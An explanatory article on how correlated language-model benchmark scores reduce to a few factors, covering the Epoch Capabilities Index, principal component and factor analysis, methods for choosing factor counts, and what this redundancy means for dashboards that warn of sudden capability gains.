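# The low-dimensional structure of language-model benchmark scores and the effective number of independent indicators

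## Benchmark dashboards as warning systems, and what redundancy means

A language model is an AI system that produces text, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for giving each model a single score. Organisations that follow AI progress and its risks display dozens of these scores on a dashboard and watch for signs that models are gaining ability faster than expected or in a dangerous area. A model that scores well in mathematics usually scores well in programming and general knowledge too, so a few underlying quantities can reproduce most of the differences in a table with dozens of columns. Statisticians call such a table low-dimensional. The "effective number" of indicators estimates how many unrelated benchmarks would be equivalent to the correlated set.

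### From scores to warnings

A score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model solves, and it depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, ran the same test sixteen times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt. A few older models scored around 15% on the same test, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they did not write their answers in the required format.

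People turn such scores into warnings in two ways. They may set a threshold in advance, say 50% on a test of hacking skill, and call for closer testing or stricter safeguards once a model passes it. Or they may fit a trend line to past scores and issue a warning when new models score well above it.

Suppose that forty lines on a dashboard all turn upward in the same spring, and that each had a one in ten chance of doing so by luck. If the lines were independent, the chance of any five given lines turning up together by luck would be one in 100,000. An observer could then dismiss luck after looking at five charts and treat the other thirty-five as overwhelming confirmation. But if the five lines are copies of one another, the chance is still one in ten. The calculation that assumes independence is wrong to the extent that the lines share causes, even though it is the natural one to make when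 looking at many charts.

An indicator is redundant to the extent that the other indicators already provide the information it would add. Redundant indicators can still be useful. Ten thermometers in one room together measure its temperature more accurately than one does, because their errors partly cancel, but they don't measure the temperature in the cellar.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

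Epoch's Benchmarking Hub is a public dashboard of this sort, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses it into one number per model. In September 2026 the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Older sources give smaller counts because the collection has grown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) set out the original method with 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and an older copy of Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks.

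Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for 14 from developers' own reports. The total of 59 counts some closely related benchmarks separately. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appears four times because its two difficulty bands each have an old and a corrected version. A model with scores on both versions contributes only the corrected one. ARC-AGI, OSWorld and CL-bench appear twice each. Merging these related entries reduces the count to 53, even before any correlations are computed.

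The data form a score matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most cells are empty; Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of 6,802. One reason is that the best models eventually score near the top of a benchmark, which then no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this takes one to three years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common.

The index gets round this by chaining. If some models took both an easy test and a medium one, and others took both the medium test and a hard one, their overlapping results fix how much harder each test is than the last, and every model can go on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The formula is

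expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows that some of a benchmark's questions are faulty, so that the best attainable score counts as one. The fit then finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of plausible values for each. The units are arbitrary: Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models carry meaning.

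In the methodology's worked example, two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the rise takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. On a chart, the first looks like a sudden jump and the second like slow progress, but in the formula both result from the same rise in capability. Every threshold on every benchmark then corresponds to a point on a single capability scale, so forty alarms at forty thresholds show, apart from noise, how far the best model has moved along that scale.

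Real models do not fit the formula exactly, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture a model's abilities; they chose it for simplicity. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The method also does not correct for duplicate benchmarks. Arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index, even though the halves test nothing new.

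Ho and colleagues also built a trend alarm that uses the index. It finds the date at which the line through the best models bends most clearly, divides the slope after that date by the slope before, and goes off if the ratio exceeds 2. In simulated histories with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it still went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation, which seems right given that false-alarm rate.

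On the real record, the alarm detected a bend in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just short of going off. Epoch's later figures, which split the models by type instead of by date, are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Their ratio of 2.3 would have set off the alarm. Individual scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans about five and a half months of progress at the current pace.

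Developers use this kind of check in their safety work. Anthropic included an ECI trajectory among the autonomy evaluations in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, gives a slope ratio of 1.86 to about 4.3 depending on where the analyst puts the break, so an alarm set at 2 would not go off at the lower figure.

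### Variance, correlation and eigenvalues in a small example

An invented table of five models and three benchmarks is enough to show the statistics.

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 55 | 70 |

The variance of a benchmark is the average squared difference between its scores and their mean. For X the mean is 30, the differences are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the variance is 200. Y's variance is 50, because its scores lie closer together. Analysts usually standardize the scores so that widely spread benchmarks don't dominate. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Every benchmark then has mean 0 and variance 1. X becomes −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41, and Y becomes −0.71, −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0.71.

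The correlation of two benchmarks is the average product of their standardized scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. For X and Y the five products are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 0.8. The same models are strong or weak on both benchmarks, but A and B swap places, as do D and E.

Principal component analysis shows how much of this two-column table a single column could preserve. The correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal (each benchmark with itself) and 0.8 off it. Multiplying it by the equal weights (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), the same weights scaled by 1.8. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), the same weights scaled by 0.2. A set of weights that the matrix only scales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector defines a principal component, which is a weighted sum of the benchmarks. Here the two components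 are roughly the average of X and Y and the difference between them. When the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the eigenvalue is the component's variance.

Two standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 2, and 1.8 of it lies along their average, so one component explains 90% of the variance. But one component would explain 50% even if the benchmarks were unrelated, because both eigenvalues would be 1. With forty unrelated benchmarks, it would explain only 2.5%. A published share of variance therefore means little without the number of benchmarks analyzed.

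Z has a correlation of exactly zero with both X and Y. Adding Z to the table gives eigenvalues of 1.8, 1 and 0.2, which total 3, so the first component's share falls to 60%. X and Y are as redundant as before, but the table now includes information they do not cover. The three benchmarks together carry roughly two benchmarks' worth of separate information, though there is more than one way to calculate that number from the eigenvalues.

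The first component gives Z a weight of zero. Someone who keeps only that component because it explains most of the variance would not notice if a new model doubled the usual score on Z. This may be acceptable in a summary of general ability, but that jump could be the one event a warning system needs to catch.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call benchmarks redundant may mean that the benchmarks rank models alike, that their scores move together over time, or that they would fail to warn of the same problems. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others.

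Epoch AI directly measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. It computed rank correlations, which use each model's place in the order instead of its score, for every pair in a set of benchmarks from its Hub. The median was 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and nearly as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different categories. There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The analysis required only five models in common per pair, and with five models a single swap of neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. More important, some benchmarks include models released years apart, which are easy to rank. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL of 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 of 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same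 order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement about their order.

Two benchmarks can rank models identically but show different progress over time, because a ranking ignores the size of the steps. If four successive models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one benchmark and 1, 2, 3 and 90 on another, the rankings match, but only the second benchmark shows a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how four measures changed over time: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. The first three accelerated, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration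 would have been hard to detect.

The acceleration is well supported, appearing in three of the four measures, but those three are less independent than their number suggests. The mathematics index is built from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME contest, all of which also feed the ECI, and METR's time horizons are now among the ECI's inputs too. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have trained hardest. The estimated start of the acceleration also varies, with Epoch AI dating it to April 2024 in the ECI and to October 2024 in the time horizons.

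The most important question for a dashboard is whether its benchmarks fail together as warnings, and correlations between scores are least useful for answering it. A warning fails if it goes off when nothing has happened or stays silent when something has. Suppose the questions of benchmark X leak into a model's training data. The model's score on X jumps while its score on Y stays the same, and the disagreement exposes the leak even though the two benchmarks correlate at 0.8. Now suppose a developer tunes a model for benchmarks in general, as Epoch AI suspects some makers of openly downloadable models do more aggressively than others. Scores on X, Y and Z may then all rise without a matching gain in real ability, and nobody could have predicted this from the zero correlation between X and Z in earlier models.

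Benchmarks can also all miss the same change in ability. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 more to build a separate index for that field. If a model suddenly became much better at breaking into computers but at nothing else, nearly all of the 59 lines could stay where they were. Analyzing those lines would not reveal the gap, because a score matrix contains no data on abilities that nobody tested.

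It also has no column for whether past alarms were right. Ho and colleagues could count false alarms because they simulated the history themselves and knew when nothing had accelerated. To do the same for real models, someone would first have to establish by other means what the models could do, and when.

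## How factors are extracted from a table of scores

Unlike the small table of benchmarks X, Y and Z, real score matrices have gaps, duplicates and scores near 0 or 100%. Analysts therefore make several choices both before and after computing eigenvalues, and most of these choices can change how many factors they find.

### Choosing rows and columns

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks in a table with 92% of its cells empty. They merged duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. Requiring at least 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark would have left 41 models and 69 benchmarks, with 48% of the cells filled. They acknowledge that other cut-offs would have been equally reasonable.

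Requiring a complete table discards more data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, started with 548 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same conditions. Of these, 421 had enough scores to keep, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The twelve exclude MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, because requiring it would have left at most 66 rows. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) bases its principal component analysis on 19 models and five benchmarks. It reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but MMLU-Pro is not among the five. In both studies, the choice of columns excluded a benchmark that could have provided evidence against a single factor.

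Duplicates distort the result in a different way. Entering benchmark Z twice in the small table changes the eigenvalues from 1.8, 1 and 0.2 to 2, 1.8, 0.2 and 0. Z is now the largest component only because it appears twice, although no other benchmark resembles it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore keep one row per model and one column per family of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, whose title refers to a second component on which Claude models score highest, uses each model's best result across its reasoning settings.

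Zhu kept the configurations separate and merged them only as a check. Merging raised the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%, although it shrank the complete table only from 96 rows to 89. Such a large change suggests that the percentage is unstable.

### Transforming and standardizing

A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, and this alone can create the appearance of a second factor. Suppose that a single capability fully determines the scores of five models, which get 12, 50, 88, 98 and 99.8% on an easy benchmark and 0.2, 2, 12, 50 and 88% on a hard one. The strong models' scores bunch near 100% on the easy benchmark and the weak models' scores bunch near 0% on the hard one, so the correlation between the benchmarks is only 0.74. A principal component analysis would therefore put 13% of the variance in a second component.

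The logit undoes the squeezing by replacing a score s, in percent, with log(s / (100 − s)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2 at 88% and about 4 at 98%. On this scale, neighbouring models are 2 units apart on both benchmarks and the correlation is 1. The logit is the inverse of the curve in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If scores followed that curve exactly, the logit of every score would equal a(C − D), which is linear in capability, and one component would explain all the variance. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8% with logits, and to 94.5% with ranks in place of scores. The curve may therefore account for some of what looks like a second ability in raw percentages.

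A drawback of the transformation is that a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, even though on a test of 100 questions the smaller rise may come from one lucky answer. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% would become infinite, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first move them slightly inwards. They don't transform ratings without an upper limit, such as Elo scores.

The next step is to standardize each benchmark's scores, which goes wrong when a benchmark has very few of them. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* describes a benchmark with only two known scores in the data used for fitting. The two scores were close, so their standard deviation was tiny, and another model's score on that benchmark came out 15 standard deviations above the mean. Requiring a minimum number of scores per benchmark guards against this.

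In that 2026 paper, the one bad column raised a standard prediction method's typical error to 1.41 standard deviations on the column's portion of the data.

### Filling the gaps

Analysts can avoid filling in missing scores by computing each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks, as Epoch AI did for its rank correlations. But correlations computed from different sets of models may be inconsistent. If one set gives 0.9 for X and Y, another gives 0.9 for Y and Z, and a third gives 0 for X and Z, no complete table could produce all three. The correlation matrix then has an eigenvalue of −0.27, which would mean a component with negative variance.

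For its component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar cases, or nearest neighbours. Other analysts use matrix completion, which assumes that a few components generate the whole table. The Soft-Impute method, for example, puts provisional values in the gaps and finds the best approximation of the table with a chosen number of components, called the rank. It then copies the approximated values into the gaps and repeats the process until the filled-in values settle.

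Filling in a table's missing scores with a rank-2 approximation makes the table look two-dimensional, even if the real scores are not. The two components that Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpreted came from a table in which 77% of the cells were filled in this way, so it could hardly have contained a large third component. However, they checked the first component against the real scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it.

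They chose rank 2 by hiding some known scores and predicting them at different ranks, so the choice does not depend on the completed table. Rank 2 gave the smallest error for both raw scores and logits. This is good evidence about which rank predicts best, but weaker evidence about the number of abilities. Each extra component adds estimation error as well as information, so with 2,604 scores, including a real third component may make predictions less accurate. Their final prediction tool also subtracts each model's average before fitting two components, so it describes each model with three numbers, the average and a value for each component.

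They also looked at blocks of the table with no missing scores, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on thirteen. Two components explained more than 90% of the variance in every block. But with six models there can be at most five components, so the largest two must explain at least 40% of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated.

A model can also be fitted to the known cells alone, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

 

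*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) develops this approach for tables of right and wrong answers. Several latent factors determine the probability of a right answer through a logistic curve, and the fit ignores empty cells. The proofs assume that every cell has the same chance of being empty. Benchmark tables violate this assumption because popular models are run on popular tests and developers choose which results to publish. Ignoring empty cells avoids inventing scores but does not remove the bias in which scores are available.

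### Components and common factors

Principal component analysis splits the correlation matrix R exactly into one piece per component:

R = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λₚvₚvₚᵀ

Here p is the number of benchmarks, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, and v₁ is its eigenvector, written as a column of weights. The raised T turns a column into a row, so each product vvᵀ is a matrix of the same size as R. A benchmark's loading on a component is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue. This loading equals the correlation between the benchmark and the component. To simplify the data, the analyst keeps only the first few pieces.

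X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, so the first eigenvalue is 1.8 and each benchmark has a loading of 0.95 on the first component. The component accounts for 0.95², or 90%, of the variance of each. But two loadings of 0.95 imply a correlation of 0.9 between X and Y, which is above the actual 0.8. The implied correlation is too high because the method treats all variance as shared, and so fits the 1s on the diagonal of R as well as the correlations.

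The common factor model sets aside a part of each benchmark that it does not try to explain through the others:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ is a table of loadings with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. Ψ has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, where it holds each benchmark's unique variance. The squares of a benchmark's loadings add up to its communality, the part of its variance that the factors explain, and its unique variance is 1 minus that sum. For X and Y, one factor with two loadings of 0.89 reproduces the correlation of 0.8 exactly. The factor explains 80% of each benchmark and leaves 20% unique. (Two benchmarks cannot show whether the loadings really are equal; that takes at least three.)

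Principal axis factoring is a common way to fit the model. The analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of R with initial estimates of the communalities, computes eigenvectors, derives better estimates from the resulting loadings, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the common factor explains a share r of the total variance, while the first principal component explains r + (1 − r)/p. The difference is 10 percentage points for X and Y, but only half a point for forty benchmarks that correlate at 0.8. The two methods should therefore give nearly the same results for a large general factor and differ mainly on small factors that depend on a few benchmarks.

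Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, favours factor models because they allow for measurement error. Principal components absorb the errors of the particular benchmarks in the table, so they generalize less well to new ones. This argument is good for estimating an underlying ability, but factor models have a drawback for a warning system, because unique variance mixes measurement error with any real ability that only one benchmark tests. Benchmark Z correlates with neither X nor Y, so a factor model would assign all of its variance to Ψ, where it looks the same as noise, while principal component analysis would give Z its own component.

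*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to 60 models and 44 tasks and compared the resulting factors using Tucker's congruence coefficient. The coefficient is the sum of the products of the two factors' loadings on each benchmark, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. It equals 1 when the loadings are proportional, and by convention 0.95 or more means that two factors are effectively the same. The values ranged from 0.29 to 0.93. The models' scores on matching dimensions had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.73, so the choice of method changed which models looked strong on a given skill.

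Maimon and colleagues prefer the factor model, partly because its average skill score agreed better with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.73, against 0.28 for principal components. Only 13 models appeared in both data sets, and a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against their principal components than for factor analysis.

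### How many factors to keep

The oldest rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component below that carries less variance than a single standardized benchmark. This rule can keep components that reflect only chance, since the eigenvalues average 1 and chance correlations push some above it even when the benchmarks are unrelated. Maimon and colleagues combined the rule with a requirement that the factors together explain at least 85% of the variance, and arrived at eight factors.

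Refitting the analysis with 30% of the models removed rotated the eight factors by less than 14 degrees. That is reassuring, but any two of the reduced tables share many models, so this is an easier test than comparing two halves of the table with no models in common.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed eigenvalue limit of one with limits calculated from random data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies behaviour instead of benchmark scores, shows the usual procedure. It generates 500 random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps the first factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the largest eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables. It then compares the second factor's eigenvalue with the second-largest from each random table, and so on until a factor fails.

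The limit rises as the number of models falls. For p unrelated benchmarks and n models, the largest random eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/n))², which is 1.8 for twelve benchmarks and 96 models, but 5.8 for forty benchmarks and twenty models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), parallel analysis of 19 behavioural traits supported three or four factors in tables with 73 to 89 rows, but only one or two in tables with 14 to 18. The smaller tables also contained a narrower range of models, so the number of rows may not explain the whole difference.

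In Zhu's table, the first two eigenvalues are 9.53 and 0.91, and the corresponding limits from random data are 1.79 and 1.57, so parallel analysis and the eigenvalue-above-one rule both keep one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also kept one factor for 156 models and ten benchmarks, though its scores came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's.

There may be more than one factor, because parallel analysis can miss real factors when the first is very large. Twelve standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and the first component leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second component would have needed 64% of that remainder to reach the limit of 1.57. The random tables have no dominant first component, so far more variance is left for their second components.

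Zhu's prediction test supports the same conclusion. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, extracted factors from the other eleven, and used them to predict the hidden scores. For benchmarks modelled on paid work, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other scores. Two, four and five factors also predicted better than the average. These results come from linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the factors, but those methods were less accurate overall.

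*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) similarly found that parallel analysis supported up to three factors, but prediction sometimes worked better with two and sometimes with more than three.

A fourth approach is to split the models into random halves, analyze each half separately, and keep the components that appear in both. Sha and Zhao (2026) did this in *BenchScope* for BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, using results from 153 models. They also applied other rules to the same data, which shows that the rules disagree.

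| Rule applied to BigCodeBench | Number of components |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio (squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares) | 29 |
| Larger than in data with each task's results shuffled among the models | 8 |
| Enough to reproduce the ranking of the models almost perfectly | 3 |
| Stable across random halves of the models | 1, perhaps 2 |

The eigenvalue-above-one rule would give a far higher number of factors still. A table of 153 models has at most 152 components, which must account for the variance of all 1,140 tasks, so most would have eigenvalues above one.

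These counts are compatible. The first component explains only 16.5% of the variance and the second 3.8%, followed by a long tail of small ones. The participation ratio includes the tail, which is partly noise. The shuffling test removes what chance could produce, and the split-half test also removes patterns that depend on which models are in the sample. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the preprint is inconsistent elsewhere. It reports that the first component of SWE-bench Verified explains 34.4% of the variance in one place and 50.5% in another.

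Stability and prediction seem the more useful tests for a warning system, because a warning concerns models that nobody has measured yet. But both can miss a small factor that matters. A component that affects two of fifty benchmarks barely changes the average prediction error, even if one of the two measures a dangerous skill.

The number of models also limits how many components a table can have. With n models and p benchmarks, the maximum is the smaller of n − 1 and p. When Sha and Zhao cut BigCodeBench from 153 models to 10, the participation ratio fell from 29 to 7, close to the maximum of 9.

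### Rotation and names

Even after the analyst has chosen the number of factors, the data do not determine a unique set of factors. Suppose that two mathematics benchmarks each have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on two factors, and two programming benchmarks each have loadings of 0.8 and −0.4. The first factor looks like general ability and the second like a contrast between mathematics and programming. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.85 and 0.28 for mathematics and 0.28 and 0.85 for programming. The result is a mathematics factor and a programming factor, with no general factor.

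Both versions imply the same correlations: 0.80 within each subject and 0.48 between subjects. For any rotation Q, (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so both versions fit R equally well. But the first factor's share of the common variance falls from 80% to 50%, so a published share for "the first factor" is hard to interpret without knowing the rotation.

Analysts choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to read. Varimax, the most common one, keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes the squared loadings within each factor as unequal as possible, so that each benchmark tends to load strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. Zhu preferred an oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate, because the abilities in that table overlap heavily. Two pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72. None of the usual rules supported more than one factor, but a single factor holds 100% of the common variance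 by definition, so Zhu had to extract three to report the 74.5% share.

The last step is to name the factors, usually after the benchmarks with the highest loadings. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names from short descriptions of those tasks. Some names fit well. The factor for reading long documents, for example, has eight tasks with loadings of 0.79 or more. The name for the social and ethical judgment factor sounds just as definite, but very little supports it. Its highest positive loading is only 0.38, from a test of recognizing offensive comments, and the next is 0.33, from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A loading of 0.38 means the factor explains about 14% of that task's variance.

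### Whole benchmarks and single questions

The columns of the table can be whole benchmarks, categories within a benchmark or single questions, and the choice changes the result. Sha and Zhao show this with BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly. The second component explains 26% of the variance across BFCL's 20 categories, but 5% across 1,000 single questions. A likely reason is that every category counts equally, however few questions it contains, so a few unusual categories can produce a component that explains little of the variance across single questions.

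They warn that analyses of aggregate scores overstate the number of dimensions, but in one of their own examples the aggregate scores give the lower number. For MMLU-Pro, the participation ratio is 1.1 across 14 subjects and 6.8 across 12,257 questions. Averaging can cause this by cancelling most of the noise in individual questions. Suppose that 200 questions all depend weakly on one ability, and that any two correlate at only 0.1. The first component explains about 10% of the variance, and the rest looks like many small dimensions. If we split the questions into two groups of 100 and average each group, the two averages correlate at 0.92, and the first component explains 96%.

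Right-or-wrong scoring further inflates the count of dimensions. Suppose 90% of models solve an easy question, 10% solve a hard one, and every model that solves the hard one also solves the easy one. A single ability could explain this pattern, yet the correlation between the two questions is only 0.11. Sha and Zhao estimate that correcting for this effect roughly halves their counts, from 29 to about 16 for BigCodeBench.

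A dashboard shows one score per benchmark, so aggregate scores are the right data for measuring how redundant its lines are. But they are poorly suited to detecting a narrow change in ability. If a new model solves all 20 questions of a rare kind in a test of 1,000, the benchmark score rises by at most two percentage points.

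## One large factor and a few small ones: what the analyses found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models anyone can download. They found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite both studies as early evidence that benchmarks are highly redundant.

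The studies may disagree less than the number of factors each found suggests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, report that Burnell's three factors together explain 82% of the variance, close to what the single factor explained in the larger study. Factor rotation may also have split one general factor into Burnell's three.

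Ruan and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on 77 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which includes models of several sizes. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense (three tests), mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. With eight unrelated benchmarks and very many models, those shares would be 12.5% and 37.5%. Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing, so the result hardly depends on how the researchers filled the gaps. They got similar results for models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

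### Newer and larger tables

Later studies cover more benchmarks and stronger models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analyzes three score matrices. One covers the 57 subjects of MMLU, and another covers 56 tasks for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. The third combines results on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, with 31% of its cells filled.

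| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained | Factors or components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | principal components, gaps filled | first: about 50% | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | principal axis factoring | all eight: at least 85% | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | principal axis factoring | first: 75% | 1 |
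| Zhu | 96 | 12 | principal components | first: 79% | 1 |
| Smola, MMLU | 5,452 | 57 subjects | principal components | 90% | 2 |
| Smola, embedding models | 263 | 56 | principal components | 90% | 6 |
| Smola, merged leaderboards | 118 | 114 | principal components | 90% | 8 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, complete blocks | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | principal components | first: 78% to 90% | 2 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whole table | 84 | 133 | matrix completion | – | 2 |

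The counts in the last column come from different rules. Parallel analysis gave the counts of one, a prediction test gave the count of two for the whole 133-benchmark table, and the eigenvalue-above-one rule with an 85% minimum gave the count of eight skills. Smola counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

Under the same 90% rule, the complete blocks of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, with at most 13 benchmarks, need one or two components. Zhu's twelve benchmarks need at least three, because the first two eigenvalues account for only 87% of the total. The merged table of 114 benchmarks needs eight. The number of components therefore tends to rise with the number of benchmarks, as expected if most benchmarks have some variance of their own. MMLU is an exception, with two components for 57 subjects, but those subjects are sections of one test with one question format.

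The two single-factor results of about 75% to 80% agree closely, as expected, because they come from the same leaderboard. In the study of 156 models, every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of each benchmark's variance.

Epoch AI's figure of 50% is hard to reconcile with its rank correlations. If all pairs of 15 benchmarks correlated at 0.73, Epoch AI's reported median, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance. Using ranks straightens curved relationships between scores, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. The rank correlations cover only benchmarks that share at least five models with each of the others, which favours widely used tests. The component analysis also includes tests of video understanding, desktop computer use and playing Factorio, a factory-building game. None of these is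 among the twelve benchmarks that account for 80% of the first component's weight.

The rank correlations are also reported inconsistently. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary and 15 in its description of the method. It also switches the medians between the two passages, so that 0.79 is the figure for benchmarks in the same category in one and for benchmarks in different categories in the other, with 0.68 for the remaining group each time. It is therefore not certain that benchmarks in the same category correlate more strongly. They very likely do, but these figures are weak support for separate factors in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index also vary widely, with a median of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, even though every one of these benchmarks is used to calculate the index.

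### Two numbers for 133 benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos make the most specific claim in this literature, that two numbers largely determine a model's scores on all 133 benchmarks. To collect the scores, they started with the announcements and technical reports of a few recent models, added every competitor mentioned there, and continued until no new names turned up. They filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards. The 84 models range from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba made almost two thirds of them.

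The scores come from tests run in different ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different test software can shift a score by more than 5 points, and repeating a test with the same prompts can shift it by 1 to 3 points. They also give inconsistent figures for who reported the scores. They say in one place that roughly half come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials.

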